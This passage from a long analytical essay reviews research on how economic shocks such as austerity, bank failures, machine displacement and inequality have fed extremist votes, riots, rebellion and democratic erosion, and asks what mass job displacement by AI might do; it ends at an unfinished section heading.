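Some of the Nazis' gains came from the government's austerity during the slump. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared austerity across 98 cities, using city budgets, and 1,024 districts, using income tax records. They followed each place through the four elections from 1930 to 1933, so lasting differences between places, such as religion, could not distort the result. *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* (Galofré Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2020), a summary of the work, estimates that each standard deviation (a measure of how much places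 typically differ) of extra austerity raised the Nazi vote share by two to five percentage points. Brüning's own Centre Party lost the most from austerity.

The cities that cut their budgets most might have been the ones the slump hit hardest, and the slump itself might have won the Nazis votes there. To separate the effect of the cuts from that of the slump, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which was how much each city's budget had depended on central government money in 1929, before the cuts. When the central government reduced its transfers everywhere, the cities that had relied on them most lost most, whatever their politics. The estimated effect of the cuts on the Nazi vote was about 15% larger with this method than in the simple comparison. They also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different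 state budgets, and found that the Nazis gained more where austerity was more severe.

Cuts to health and welfare spending had the largest effect on the Nazi vote. In the biggest cities, death rates rose where this spending fell, and the Nazis did better where death rates rose. Controlling for death rates shrank the apparent effect of the health cuts by about a third, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that physical hardship was part of the reason. Local unemployment did not reliably predict the Nazi vote after controlling for spending. Austerity also had a larger effect in rural places with many self-employed people, which fits what King and colleagues found about who voted Nazi.

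The banking crisis had a separate effect on the Nazi vote. In July 1931 Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, collapsed after a textile company to which it had lent heavily went bankrupt. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, compared 209 cities, just under half of which had a Danatbank branch or local companies that did substantial business with the bank. In the cities with these links, incomes fell by about 8 percentage points more than elsewhere, and the Nazi vote rose by up to 2.9 points more between September 1930 and July 1932. Before the collapse, the Nazi vote had followed the same trend in both groups.

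Dresdner Bank, another of the biggest banks, failed in the same crisis and did about as much economic damage, but the Nazis did not make the same gains in the cities that depended on it. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him personally for the disaster. In towns with a history of persecuting Jews or voting for antisemitic parties, the link to Danatbank added about 6 points to the Nazi gain. The economic loss seems to have produced Nazi votes mainly where the party could blame it on someone people were already inclined to hate.

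None of these local effects is large compared with the 35-point rise in the Nazi vote. Fewer than half the cities had a link to Danatbank, so its failure directly accounts for little more than one point of the average 17-point gain between the two elections. Brüning issued his first decree only two months before the Nazi breakthrough of September 1930, so his cuts can hardly explain that result. Comparisons between places miss anything that affected the whole country equally, such as fear of what would come next or disgust with the parties in Berlin, so the true effect of the cuts and the bank failures could be larger than the local differences.

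### Which democracies were vulnerable

*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examines 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939 to find out whether Germany's experience was typical. The average vote share of parties that wanted to overthrow the political system, chiefly fascists and communists, rose from under 4% before the Depression to a peak of almost 11% afterwards. Most of the increase went to the far right.

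Short recessions did little to raise the far-right vote, which rose reliably only where output had grown slowly or shrunk over three years or more. De Bromhead and colleagues suggest that societies can usually get through a single bad year, but that some people turn to extreme solutions once they stop expecting things to improve.

How much the far right gained also depended on a country's history:

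- Where there had been democracy before 1914, its vote rose by less than 1.5 percentage points after 1929, and slow growth made little difference to it.
- In countries that had lost the First World War it rose by more than 8 points, even leaving Germany out, compared with 2.5 points in countries that had won or stayed neutral.
- It rose by 7.5 points where the far right already had seats in parliament, and by 1.3 points where it had none.

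Extremists won fewer seats in countries with a higher electoral threshold, the share of the vote a party needs to enter parliament. Germany had lost the First World War and had become a full democracy only in 1919. It also gave a party roughly one seat for every 60,000 votes, so a tiny movement could get a platform in parliament. A high threshold does not protect against a party that has already grown large, however, and the historian Richard Evans has argued that a different voting system might have given the Nazis even more seats.

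Religious divisions and a powerful landowning class, two common explanations for what happened in Germany, did not predict far-right votes across the 28 countries. The slump itself also leaves most of the rise in Germany's far-right vote unexplained. De Bromhead and colleagues estimate that a fall in growth like Germany's would add about 5 percentage points to the far-right vote, or about 8 in a country without democracy before 1914. The actual increase was 40 points if the German National People's Party is counted as having turned against democracy only after 1928, and 19 points if that party and the German People's Party are counted as far right throughout.

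The study is also about votes, and a democracy can fall without a large extremist vote. In 1934, the heads of government of Estonia and Latvia suspended democracy themselves. The results therefore show where extremist parties were likely to grow, but not where they or anyone else would take over the state.

### Britain, the United States and Sweden

The British crisis began much like the German one. In August 1931 the Labour cabinet split over whether to cut unemployment benefit to reassure foreign lenders, and the government fell. But the Conservative-dominated coalition that replaced it cut the benefit and won an election that October with about two-thirds of the vote and 554 of 615 seats. That autumn Britain also abandoned the gold standard, which tied the currency to gold, and could then lower interest rates. More than a fifth of insured workers were unemployed at the peak, but output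 fell far less than in Germany. Oswald Mosley, a former Labour minister, founded a new party that won no seats in 1931, and his later fascist movement never won any.

The United States is harder to explain than Britain, because its slump was about as severe as Germany's. In November 1932 Americans replaced President Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt, the candidate of the other established party. The Socialist and Communist candidates together won less than 3% of the vote. The political scientists Sidney Verba and Kay Schlozman attributed the lack of radicalism to Americans' belief in individual effort and their optimism about the future. The economist Roger Myerson has pointed instead to flaws in the Weimar constitution.

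One flaw in Germany's constitution was the power it gave the president. Hindenburg could dissolve parliament, replace laws with decrees and choose a chancellor whom parliament did not support. Together these powers let him keep governments in office for almost three years without a parliamentary majority. Germany's conservatives still had access to the president after they had lost most of their voters. Neither Hoover nor a British prime minister had a comparable way to stay in power after losing an election.

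German voters also had few ways to vote against austerity without voting against democracy. The Social Democrats, the obvious opposition, were keeping Brüning in office to block Hitler. The conservative German National People's Party was split over the first decree. That left the Nazis and the Communists as the main parties campaigning against the cuts. In the United States, voters angry with the government could vote for the Democrats.

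Sweden is the best evidence that a democratic party could have filled this gap. It had adopted universal suffrage only in 1921 and elected its parliament by proportional representation, so it shared two of Germany's supposed weaknesses. The Social Democrats campaigned for public works to create jobs, took office in 1932 and won over the farmers' party the next year by agreeing to support farm prices. The deal offered something to both the unemployed and small farmers, who had turned to opposite extremes in Germany. De Bromhead and colleagues note that the left made substantial gains only where Social Democrats promoted active policies of this kind, as in Sweden.

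But Sweden also had a milder slump than Germany and had stayed out of the war. These four countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to establish which difference was decisive. The clearest lesson is that the cost of unemployment can bring down a government without ending democracy. It brought down governments in both Germany and Britain, but British democracy survived. If AI caused severe job losses and established parties still had little to say about them, a party hostile to democracy could be largely alone in addressing them, as the Nazis and Communists were in opposing austerity.

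### How long the political effects of a crisis last

The Depression combined falling output, unemployment and a financial crisis, so we cannot tell from it alone which of them caused the political damage. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) tries to separate them using 827 elections in 20 rich countries from 1870 to 2014. It defines a financial crisis as a banking crisis with bank runs, large losses, and rescues or forced mergers. It compares recessions that came with such a crisis to ordinary recessions, and to unusually severe ones in which the banking system did not fail.

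Their table of results for the far right begins in 1919. It shows the approximate percentage change in the far right's vote share five years after the downturn began, so a rise of a third means going from, say, 6% of the vote to 8%.

| Type of downturn | 1919–2014 | 1919–38 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession with a financial crisis | +33 | +38 | +36 |
| Ordinary recession | +8 | +22 | +9 |
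| Severe recession without a financial crisis | +12 | +26 | +29 |

Over the whole period, the far right's vote share rose by about a third after financial crises and little after ordinary recessions. The far left did not gain in the same way. Street protests rose after financial crises from about 1.2 to nearly 3 a year in the average country. Since 1950, governing parties have lost votes after financial crises but not after ordinary recessions.

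The contrast is weaker in the interwar years, which matter most here. The far right also gained by about a fifth after ordinary recessions in that period, which is not statistically distinguishable from its gain after financial crises. Since 1950, its estimated gain after severe recessions without a financial crisis is 29%, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or well above the figure for financial crises. Funke and colleagues' conclusion that financial crises are different therefore rests largely on comparing them with mild recessions in stable, postwar democracies.

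In most cases the political effects faded. The far right's gains peaked about five years after the crisis began. By the eighth year they were no longer statistically different from zero, although the estimate was still as high as 20% in the tenth. Support for governing parties also returned to normal. Parliaments took longest to recover, and the extra parties remained for about a decade.

This is encouraging for countries that keep holding elections. Voters who had moved to the far right moved back, or their children voted differently, or a new government got the credit for recovery. But Hitler was appointed only eighteen months after Danatbank collapsed, and after March 1933 German voters had no further chance to change their minds. A five-year surge is long enough to end a democracy if the people it brings to power abolish elections in that time, and how long the dictatorship then lasts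 is a separate question.

### Job losses without a crash

The postwar record is a poor guide to how voters would react if AI displaced millions of workers while banks remained sound. It suggests a milder political reaction than the one to the 2008 financial crisis, but both Funke and colleagues and de Bromhead and colleagues measured hard times by falling or slow-growing output. An economy in which AI raised output while cutting jobs would not count as being in recession. Neither study included a case quite like this, so we cannot tell from them whether voters would react to the lost jobs or be reassured by the growth.

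*The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) suggests why financial crises might have worse political effects than other economic shocks. Voters may see an oil shock or a war as bad luck, but blame a banking crisis on policy failures and favouritism. Governments then rescue the banks, which makes people angrier, and creditors and debtors fight over who should bear the losses. The paper does not test these explanations.

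Voters might treat displacement by AI as bad luck if they think of new technology as nobody's fault. But they might instead blame the companies, which would be choosing to replace people and whose owners would be getting visibly richer as a result. If governments had also subsidised those companies, this would closely resemble the bank rescues. The contrast between Danatbank and Dresdner Bank suggests that the political effect would depend heavily on whether a party could find someone to blame, even someone who had nothing to do with the losses.

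If people's old jobs never came back, their grievance might also take longer to fade. After financial crises, the far-right vote fell back while economies generally recovered, but nobody has yet shown whether it fell because of the recovery or simply because time passed.

Rising output would remove one cause of the German disaster, the government's shortage of money. After 1930 German cities and states could no longer borrow abroad, and historians still dispute whether Chancellor Brüning had a real alternative to cutting spending. A government with a growing economy would be less constrained, but it would still have to settle who should pay for the unemployed. Disagreement over that question brought down the German coalition in 1930 and the British government in 1931.

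Displacement might also lead to a financial crash. If enough households lost their wages and stopped paying their mortgages at once, banks would be in trouble even while the companies using AI prospered.

Mass job losses in a slump have led to surges in extremist votes, and in one observed case, Germany, such a surge led to dictatorship after conservative elites let the extremists into power. Expecting the same effects from displacement by machines, while output grows and banks stay sound, is an extrapolation.

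## When has displacement led to revolt, and when has it not?

Germans in 1932 could vote against the parties they blamed. English farm labourers in 1830 and the boatmen of Qing China had no vote, so those who lost their work could only put up with it, leave or fight, and some fought. In other countries, much larger job losses have led to demonstrations, new parties and changes of government, but not to revolt.

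### Two accounts of why people rebel

Economists usually explain rebellion by its opportunity cost, meaning what a person gives up by taking part. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful revolt would be worth 100 to a labourer and has a one in five chance of success, so joining is worth 20 to him on average. If he would lose 25 in wages by joining, he stays at work. If a machine cuts those wages to 10, he joins, unless his fear of punishment outweighs the net gain of 10.

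The risk of revolt also depends on how much wealth there is to seize. The economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó argued in 2011 that a boom discourages fighting if the money goes to workers, but encourages it if the money goes to owners, because there is then more to take. Machines that replace workers lower wages and raise owners' profits, so on this theory they increase the risk of revolt in both ways. With AI, the incentive to seize wealth may be weak, because a captured data centre is worth little to people who cannot run it.

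Many people have little to lose at any time, yet very few rebel. The rival account therefore holds that revolt depends on organisation (leaders, meeting places, people who trust one another) and on a state too weak to stop it. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that poor countries had more civil wars, but that ethnic divisions and lack of democracy did little to predict them. They interpreted poverty mainly as a sign that a government's police and roads did not reach the villages. If they are right, a rich state with a working police force could survive mass displacement that would bring down a poor one.

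Researchers have tested the opportunity-cost account with world crop prices. When the price of coffee falls, farm work in coffee-growing countries pays less, for reasons unrelated to local politics. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) found that such price changes did not start new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the country was already at high risk. It did find that higher prices made existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly.

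Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalysed the same data, covering 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and reached a different answer by averaging export prices differently. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each crop by its share of recent exports, so the weights changed over time. But trouble often disrupts farming before a war begins, so changing weights mix the effect of prices with the effect of the trouble. Ciccone kept the weights fixed and found that a fairly large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) cut the chance of a civil war starting by about 30%. Ciccone also summarises a review of earlier studies in which higher farm prices reduced fighting while higher oil and gas prices increased it, which is consistent with the Dal Bós' argument.

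Direct evidence on unemployment is less favourable to the theory. *Do Working Men Rebel* (Berman, Felter and Shapiro, 2009) compared unemployment with insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, and found that places with more unemployment had fewer attacks on government and allied forces. One possible reason, according to Wilson Quarterly (2012), is that checkpoints and other security measures suppress attacks but also damage local business. The researchers cautioned that unemployment might still draw men to insurgency, with stronger influences hiding the effect. Even so, where an organised insurgency already exists, unemployment seems to matter less than what the state is doing.

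### English labourers and the threshing machine

The Swing riots, named after the invented "Captain Swing" whose signature appeared on threatening letters, are the best-measured case of revolt against machines. They also show how people responded when jobs fell but output did not, unlike in the Depression, when both fell together. With threshing machines, farmers could separate the same amount of grain from its husks using far fewer people, so their profits rose while labourers lost work.

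Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth report in *Rage against the Machines* (2020) that a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-powered one the work of ten. The machines created no skilled jobs for the men they replaced, since horses, women and boys could operate them. Where machines had spread, winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher, but summer unemployment was no different.

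Rioting began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties. More than 3,000 incidents followed over the next two years, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for farms for sale with a machine and for manufacturers' lists of customers. They added machines mentioned in official farm surveys. Across the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 13.6% of those with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one. The true difference may be larger, because many machines never appeared in print. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertised one.

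The comparison could also mislead because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or because something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and heavy British clay was bad for wheat. A parish entirely on clay had about 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no clay. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 6.4 riots per machine.

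That estimate is implausibly large if taken literally, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots and the simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4 extra riots per machine. Unrecorded machines probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates. If newspapers and surveys recorded only one machine in nine, as the 320 parishes suggest, clay reduced the real number of machines by nine times the recorded amount, and the effect falls to about 0.7 riots per machine. The case that machines caused riots does not depend on the exact figure. Clay parishes resembled the others in poor relief, occupations and population density, and they had no less unrest before 1830.

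Labourers who could find other work were less likely to riot. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, because labourers there could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep and depended entirely on wages. Both findings fit the opportunity-cost account, but they rest on simple comparisons because the soil method is too imprecise for smaller groups of parishes.

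Organisation mattered too. Riots were more frequent in crowded parishes and in those near the village where they began, so people seem to have copied their neighbours. Parishes that had probably sent more men to the Napoleonic wars also had more riots, which suggests that former soldiers played a part. Machines had been spreading quickly since about 1810, but labourers rose only after a wet summer, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

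After the army put down the riots, a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The riots helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote, though not the labourers.

### Boatmen on China's Grand Canal

In China, the loss of work along the Grand Canal contributed to decades of armed rebellion. For centuries the government had shipped tax grain from the south to Beijing on the canal, which ran almost 1,800 kilometres. It maintained the canal and let the grain boats carry other goods duty-free, so towns on the route depended on shipping, inns and trade. Those jobs disappeared when the government switched to sea transport, which was faster and cheaper and needed less labour. Linqing, a trading city on the northern section, shrank from more than 200,000 people in the late eighteenth century to fewer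 than 50,000 by the early twentieth.

In *Rebel on the Canal*, Cao and Chen (2022) studied 575 counties in six provinces between 1650 and 1911, using official Qing records of when and where each uprising began. After 1826, rebellions in the 73 counties on the Grand Canal increased by an additional 117% relative to the others. That percentage is measured against a low average of 0.033 rebellions a year per million people, so the increase amounts to about one extra rebellion every 26 years per million inhabitants, based on the population in 1600.

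The increase in rebellion came entirely from counties along the canal's northern section, which silted up. Counties south of the Yellow River, where boats could still use the canal, did not become more rebellious. Counties along the Yangtze, the coast and the main courier roads did not either, so the result does not simply reflect a general rise in rebellion along trade routes. The effect was smaller in canal counties that could trade by a courier road instead, much as factory towns had reduced unrest in the English countryside.

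The 1826 date is the weakest part of the study. That year's sea shipment was an experiment after floods had breached the canal. The government restored canal shipping in 1827, kept repairing the canal for at least two more decades and did not permanently stop sending grain by it until after 1855. *Shuo Chen & Yiming Cao*, a polemical blog post by Brunet, quotes the Yale legal historian Taisu Zhang at length. Zhang asked how a one-year experiment could have disturbed the region for twenty years, but he thought the basic conclusion, that the grain route greatly affected the region's stability, was probably correct. No journal seems to have published a comment on the question.

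Cao and Chen acknowledge that the canal reopened, but argue that merchants now expected it to close and that traffic began to decline. Their data give this some support. Rebellions on the canal rose in the decade after 1826, fell in the next, when shipping partly recovered, and rose again from the late 1840s. Their other evidence, a 30% fall in trade at one customs post between 1818 and 1831, is weaker because that period starts eight years before the 1826 experiment. In *Canal and trade*, Chen, Li and Yao (2024) also date the closure to 1826 and find that grain markets became 30% less integrated, but this is not an independent check because Chen worked on both papers.

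If the canal's decline began only in the 1840s, it overlapped with the Taiping Rebellion of 1851 to 1864, a civil war that increased violence across the region. Total rebellions across all the counties rose from 1.35 a year before the canal's decline to 10.55 a year afterwards. Cao and Chen found a larger effect when they left out counties where the Taiping had fought or ruled. Together with the contrast between north and south, this makes it likely that losing the canal caused some rebellions, though how many depends on when the decline began, which is disputed.

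The boatmen had lost their pay, and they were unusually well organised. An officially approved boatmen's association had more than 50,000 registered members by the late eighteenth century. As the canal declined, some boatmen's groups turned into gangs and secret societies, and leaders of the Green Gang, a powerful criminal organisation of the early twentieth century, came disproportionately from places near the canal. State weakness seems to have mattered less. Existing rebel armies did not attack or retreat into canal counties more often than before, as they might have if the government had withdrawn its troops. This test is indirect, because Cao and Chen had no measure of policing itself.

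Displacement made the region more violent for decades, but none of these uprisings ended the dynasty, which ruled until 1912, most of a century after the displacement.

### Mass job losses that did not end in revolt

Modern governments have survived job losses far larger than those along the canal. The figures for Russia understate the hardship, because many firms kept workers on without paying them.

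| Place and period | Economic loss | Political result |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1995–2003 | State employment fell from about 113 million to 69 million | Many local protests; the Communist Party kept power |
| Poland, 1990–93 | Unemployment rose from almost nothing to about 16% | Strikes; former communists won the 1993 election |
| Russia, 1991–98 | Output fell by about 40%; unemployment reached about 13% | Strikes over unpaid wages; no workers' revolt |
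| Spain, 2007–13 | Unemployment rose from about 8% to 27% | Mass protests; new parties entered parliament |
| Greece, 2008–13 | Unemployment rose from about 8% to 28% | Riots; the main governing party lost most of its voters |

Part of the fall in China's state employment came from firms changing ownership, but state enterprises also laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003, according to official figures. Russia had an armed clash between the president and parliament in 1993, but unemployed workers did not start it.

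Compensation is the explanation that fits most of these cases. Chinese firms kept many of their laid-off workers on the books for up to three years and paid them a living allowance. Many had also bought their flats cheaply from their employers, so they kept their homes when they lost their jobs. Poland and Hungary moved large numbers of workers into early retirement or onto disability pensions. The political scientist Pieter Vanhuysse argued in 2006 that this also divided people who might otherwise have protested together, since pensioners, the unemployed and those still in work now wanted different things. In Spain and Greece, where the state gave young people little support, many families lived partly on a grandparent's pension.

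Others found other ways to support themselves, as English labourers near factory towns had done. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year, and private firms were hiring, though often not the middle-aged workers who had lost state jobs. About 400,000 people of working age left Greece between 2008 and 2013. Many immigrants in Spain went home. Russians grew food on garden plots and took informal work.

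Spain and Greece also had few young people, with a median age above 40. In England in the 1820s, about four in ten people were under 15. The political scientist Henrik Urdal found in 2006 that countries where people aged 15 to 24 made up more than 35% of adults had about two and a half times the risk of armed conflict of countries with an age structure typical of rich countries. A young population alone does not cause revolt, but an ageing country has fewer people of the usual fighting age.

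Repression is easiest to see in China. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who interviewed workers in the north-eastern industrial region, found that they usually protested factory by factory, against their own managers and city officials, over unpaid wages and pensions. The authorities often made concessions to these protesters but punished people who tried to link separate protests. In spring 2002, thousands of workers from several factories in the city of Liaoyang marched together, and a court later sentenced one of their leaders to seven years in prison. Governments now have far more powerful tools for watching and controlling protesters.

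Russia's experience suggests that people also need to know whom to blame. In 1998, when most Russian workers were waiting for overdue wages, the political scientist Debra Javeline surveyed about 2,000 adults. Those who blamed a specific culprit were more likely to protest than those who blamed everyone or could not tell whether the firm, its customers, the regional government or the federal government was at fault.

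Economic hardship did lead to revolt in Romania and Albania. In September 1991, Romanian miners angry about prices and pay travelled to Bucharest and forced the prime minister out. In Albania in early 1997, pyramid schemes collapsed after taking in savings worth nearly half the country's annual output. Crowds looted army depots, soldiers deserted, and the government lost control of the south. About 2,000 people died. Albania had an elected government again within months, with the help of foreign troops. Romania's miners had a union and a shared workplace, and Albania's army dissolved, so both cases support the view that organisation and state weakness decide whether hardship becomes revolt. Job loss was not the main grievance in either case.

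These cases do not show which of these protections matters most, because each country had several at once. Some would be weaker if AI displaced workers everywhere. Emigration helps only if there are jobs abroad, and a family can support an unemployed son or daughter only while someone in it has an income. An older population and a capable state would still reduce the risk of revolt in most rich countries.

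### Does AI create the conditions for political violence?

Some writers now argue that AI is bringing back the conditions that produced earlier revolts. In *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, published on the technology site Futurism, Wilkins gives a simple version of this argument, that mass unemployment would leave millions of people with nothing to lose. Wilkins concedes that such unemployment is still a major "if".

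The most developed version is a paper by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada. Veilleux-Lepage (2026), in *Beyond Misuse*, argues that researchers on terrorism have concentrated on how violent people might use AI and have neglected what AI does to society. The paper divides the grievances that AI could cause into three kinds:

- economic ones, such as lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the local costs of data centres;
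- political ones, such as surveillance, military use and the failure of governments to regulate;
- personal ones, such as loss of community and identity, or direct harm from an AI system.

These grievances might turn violent for two further reasons. First, when an algorithm rejects a benefits claim or software replaces a worker, no identifiable person has decided to harm that individual. Veilleux-Lepage expects this "accountability gap" to shift anger to visible targets, such as executives, researchers, local politicians or power substations. Second, people whom institutions are too slow to help may conclude that peaceful remedies are no longer available, which the paper treats as the usual step between grievance and violence.

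The paper opens with two incidents from April 2026. A 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, leaving a note that read "No Data Centers". Investigators found writings by the first suspect about AI causing human extinction, and the second attacker objected to the data centre, so neither case appears to concern lost work. The incidents are evidence that AI can motivate political violence, but not that displacement does.

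Veilleux-Lepage says the paper proposes a theory and does not test it on data. Hundreds of millions of people have some of these grievances, but fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone, so Veilleux-Lepage claims only that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence, not sufficient.

The accountability gap could just as easily prevent collective protest because, unlike a lone attack, a revolt needs many people to agree on a target. Russians who could not identify a culprit protested less, and workers who cannot say who replaced them might do the same. But a party or movement can supply a culprit when the real one is unclear. Nazi newspapers, for example, won votes for the party by blaming one bank's failure on its Jewish director.

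The evidence on who feels aggrieved is also mixed. Veilleux-Lepage cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which unfavourable views of AI exceeded favourable ones by 44 points among people aged 18 to 34, while men over 50 were slightly favourable. Veilleux-Lepage takes this as a sign that hostility follows exposure to job loss. But young people may dislike AI for other reasons, and in Jacobs's four-country survey, workers who expected AI to replace them were slightly more positive than others about its effect on politics.

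The paper's claim about closed institutions has more historical support. Labourers in 1830 had no vote, and Chinese boatmen had no legal way to contest the government's decision. Spaniards and Greeks could vote, and they used their votes to punish the governing parties. Veilleux-Lepage also suggests that violence over machines faded in Britain as regulation and welfare arrived, while noting that historians dispute this. The army and the courts had already crushed the Swing riots by then, so the effects of reform are hard to separate from those of repression. The violence may also have partly worked. The paper cites research showing that the riots slowed the spread of threshing machines in the counties they affected.

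Displacement has been linked to riots and local rebellion in England and China, but it is an extrapolation to say that AI would have the same effect in rich, ageing democracies with police and welfare systems. There is no clear precedent for a revolt by displaced workers bringing down a modern state, and the idea that one would is speculative.

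## Does the inequality that displacement could create weaken democracies?

Displacement could damage a democracy even if the people who lose their work never riot. When machines do more of the work, more of the national income goes to the machines' owners, and this small group may gain political power as its share of income grows. Economists have good evidence that automation has widened inequality, but political scientists disagree about whether inequality weakens democracy.

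### How inequality can grow while wages rise

Most adults can earn a wage but few own much capital, so a fall in the labour share usually moves income from a large group to a small one. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites official figures showing that the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019.

Autor and Kausik argue that the fall in the labour share has probably raised wages. The average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. Automation lowers the labour share but raises output per hour, so wages rise if the gain in output outweighs the fall in the share. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling both capital and labour doubles output, one labour share gives the highest possible wage, and it depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. While the actual labour share is above that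 level, further automation raises wages.

One study estimates that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve rich countries it covers. In the United States, each 1% fall in the labour share raised wages by about 2.4%, and the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

Wages and inequality can rise together. This would happen in an economy where ten people work for the same wage and one of them also owns all the capital, if automation raised national income by 30% and cut the labour share from 60% to 50%.

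| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 130 |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% |
| Each person's wage | 6 | 6.5 |
| Owner's total income | 46 | 71.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 36 | 45 |

Everyone's wage rises, but the Gini coefficient still goes up by nine points. If five of the nine people without capital also lose their jobs, and everyone else shares the same total wages, each remaining wage doubles to 13. The Gini then rises to 70 unless the government taxes some of this income to support the unemployed. Autor and Kausik's measure would record a large gain, because it averages wages over hours worked and so leaves out people without jobs.

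The American labour share fell by only about 0.1% a year over the period Autor and Kausik studied, so their data cannot show what a sudden, deep fall would do. If capital per hour stays fixed, wages must eventually drop towards zero as the labour share does. Autor and Kausik also warn that if the labour share falls because a few companies dominate their markets, wages fall with no gain in output to offset the loss. They do not dispute that inequality would grow. In their best case, workers use their higher wages to buy company shares and so receive part of the profits.

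Automation also affects inequality among workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2022 that it explains 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016, mainly because it lowered the relative pay of people who did routine tasks. But if AI displaced well-paid programmers and lawyers first, the gap between high and low wages could narrow even as the gap between workers and owners widened.

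AI's effects will also depend on how unequal a country already is. The economist Paul Krugman argues that the strongly progressive taxes and tough regulation of the postwar decades would probably have contained the damage. But AI is arriving in an American economy where wealth is more concentrated than it was in the late nineteenth century.

### Where democracies have eroded

The strongest statistical case that inequality endangers democracy is in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, published in December 2024 by the political scientists Rau and Stokes. They looked for periods of democratic backsliding, which they call erosion, in 92 democracies between 1995 and 2020.

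To identify these periods, Rau and Stokes used a method that the political scientist Melis Laebens had developed from the surveys of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks experts to rate countries every year. A country counted as eroding if its ratings had fallen over the previous five years both for checks on its leader by courts and the legislature and for checks by voters, the press and civil groups. They left out declines that did not come from a leader's attempt to gain power. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

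They then used a logit model, which turns a country's characteristics into a probability between 0 and 1. Their simplest version uses only the Gini coefficient of income after taxes and benefits. The chance that a country with a Gini of 45 is eroding in a given year can be worked out from their published figures:

- Multiply the Gini by 0.067, which gives 3.015.
- Subtract 4.934, which gives −1.919. This is the logarithm of the odds.
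- Raise e (about 2.718) to that power to get the odds, which are 0.147.
- Divide the odds by one plus the odds. The result is 0.128, or about 13%.

Sweden, with a Gini of 26.4, has a predicted risk of 4%. The United States, at 38.4, has 8.4%, and South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, has 31%. If displacement pushed the American Gini to 45, its predicted risk would rise by about half.

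These percentages are the chance that a country is in a period of erosion in a given year, not the chance that one begins. The average period lasts nine years, so the chance of a new one starting is roughly a ninth as large, or about 0.9% a year at the current American Gini and 1.4% at a Gini of 45. Over twenty years, the chance that at least one starts is about 17% at the current Gini and 25% at 45.

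The link with inequality persisted in more than 100 versions of the analysis. Rau and Stokes tried four sources of Gini data, the income and wealth of the top 1%, and another team's list of eroding countries. They also compared each country with itself over time to control for lasting national differences. National income mattered less than inequality, and older democracies were no safer than young ones. Erosion also became more common over time. Rau and Stokes think this suggests that leaders learn from one another, though anything else that worsened worldwide over the period would produce the same pattern.

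### Why a higher Gini does not guarantee a higher risk

The model describes how inequality and erosion went together in the past, but it does not show that raising a country's Gini would cause erosion, because Rau and Stokes had no natural experiment like the closing of the Grand Canal. Corruption, for example, could cause both by enriching a few people and making it easier for a leader to weaken the courts.

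Inequality is more likely to cause democratic erosion than to result from it. Bolivia and Ecuador became more equal under the presidents who eroded their democracies, Evo Morales and Rafael Correa.

The model's 1,922 yearly observations also contain only 23 periods of erosion, and a country whose democracy is eroding one year will usually still be eroding the next, so the margin of error is wide. Moving from a Gini of 38.4 to 45 could raise the odds of erosion by as little as a quarter or could nearly double them.

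A rise of that size would also be unusual. In data that the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels assembled, income Ginis typically varied by about 2.3 points within a country over the decades, and by 6.6 points between countries. An increase of 6.6 points in the United States would therefore be as large as the typical variation between countries. The model can identify other countries with a Gini of 45, but most of them differ from the United States in many other ways.

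Some recent cases don't fit the theory well. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual review (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), lists ten countries that have newly begun to move away from democracy, including Slovakia and Slovenia, whose incomes are among the most equal in the world. V-Dem defines decline more broadly than Rau and Stokes do, but these cases show that low inequality doesn't always prevent decline.

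### Do the rich have a reason to undermine democracy?

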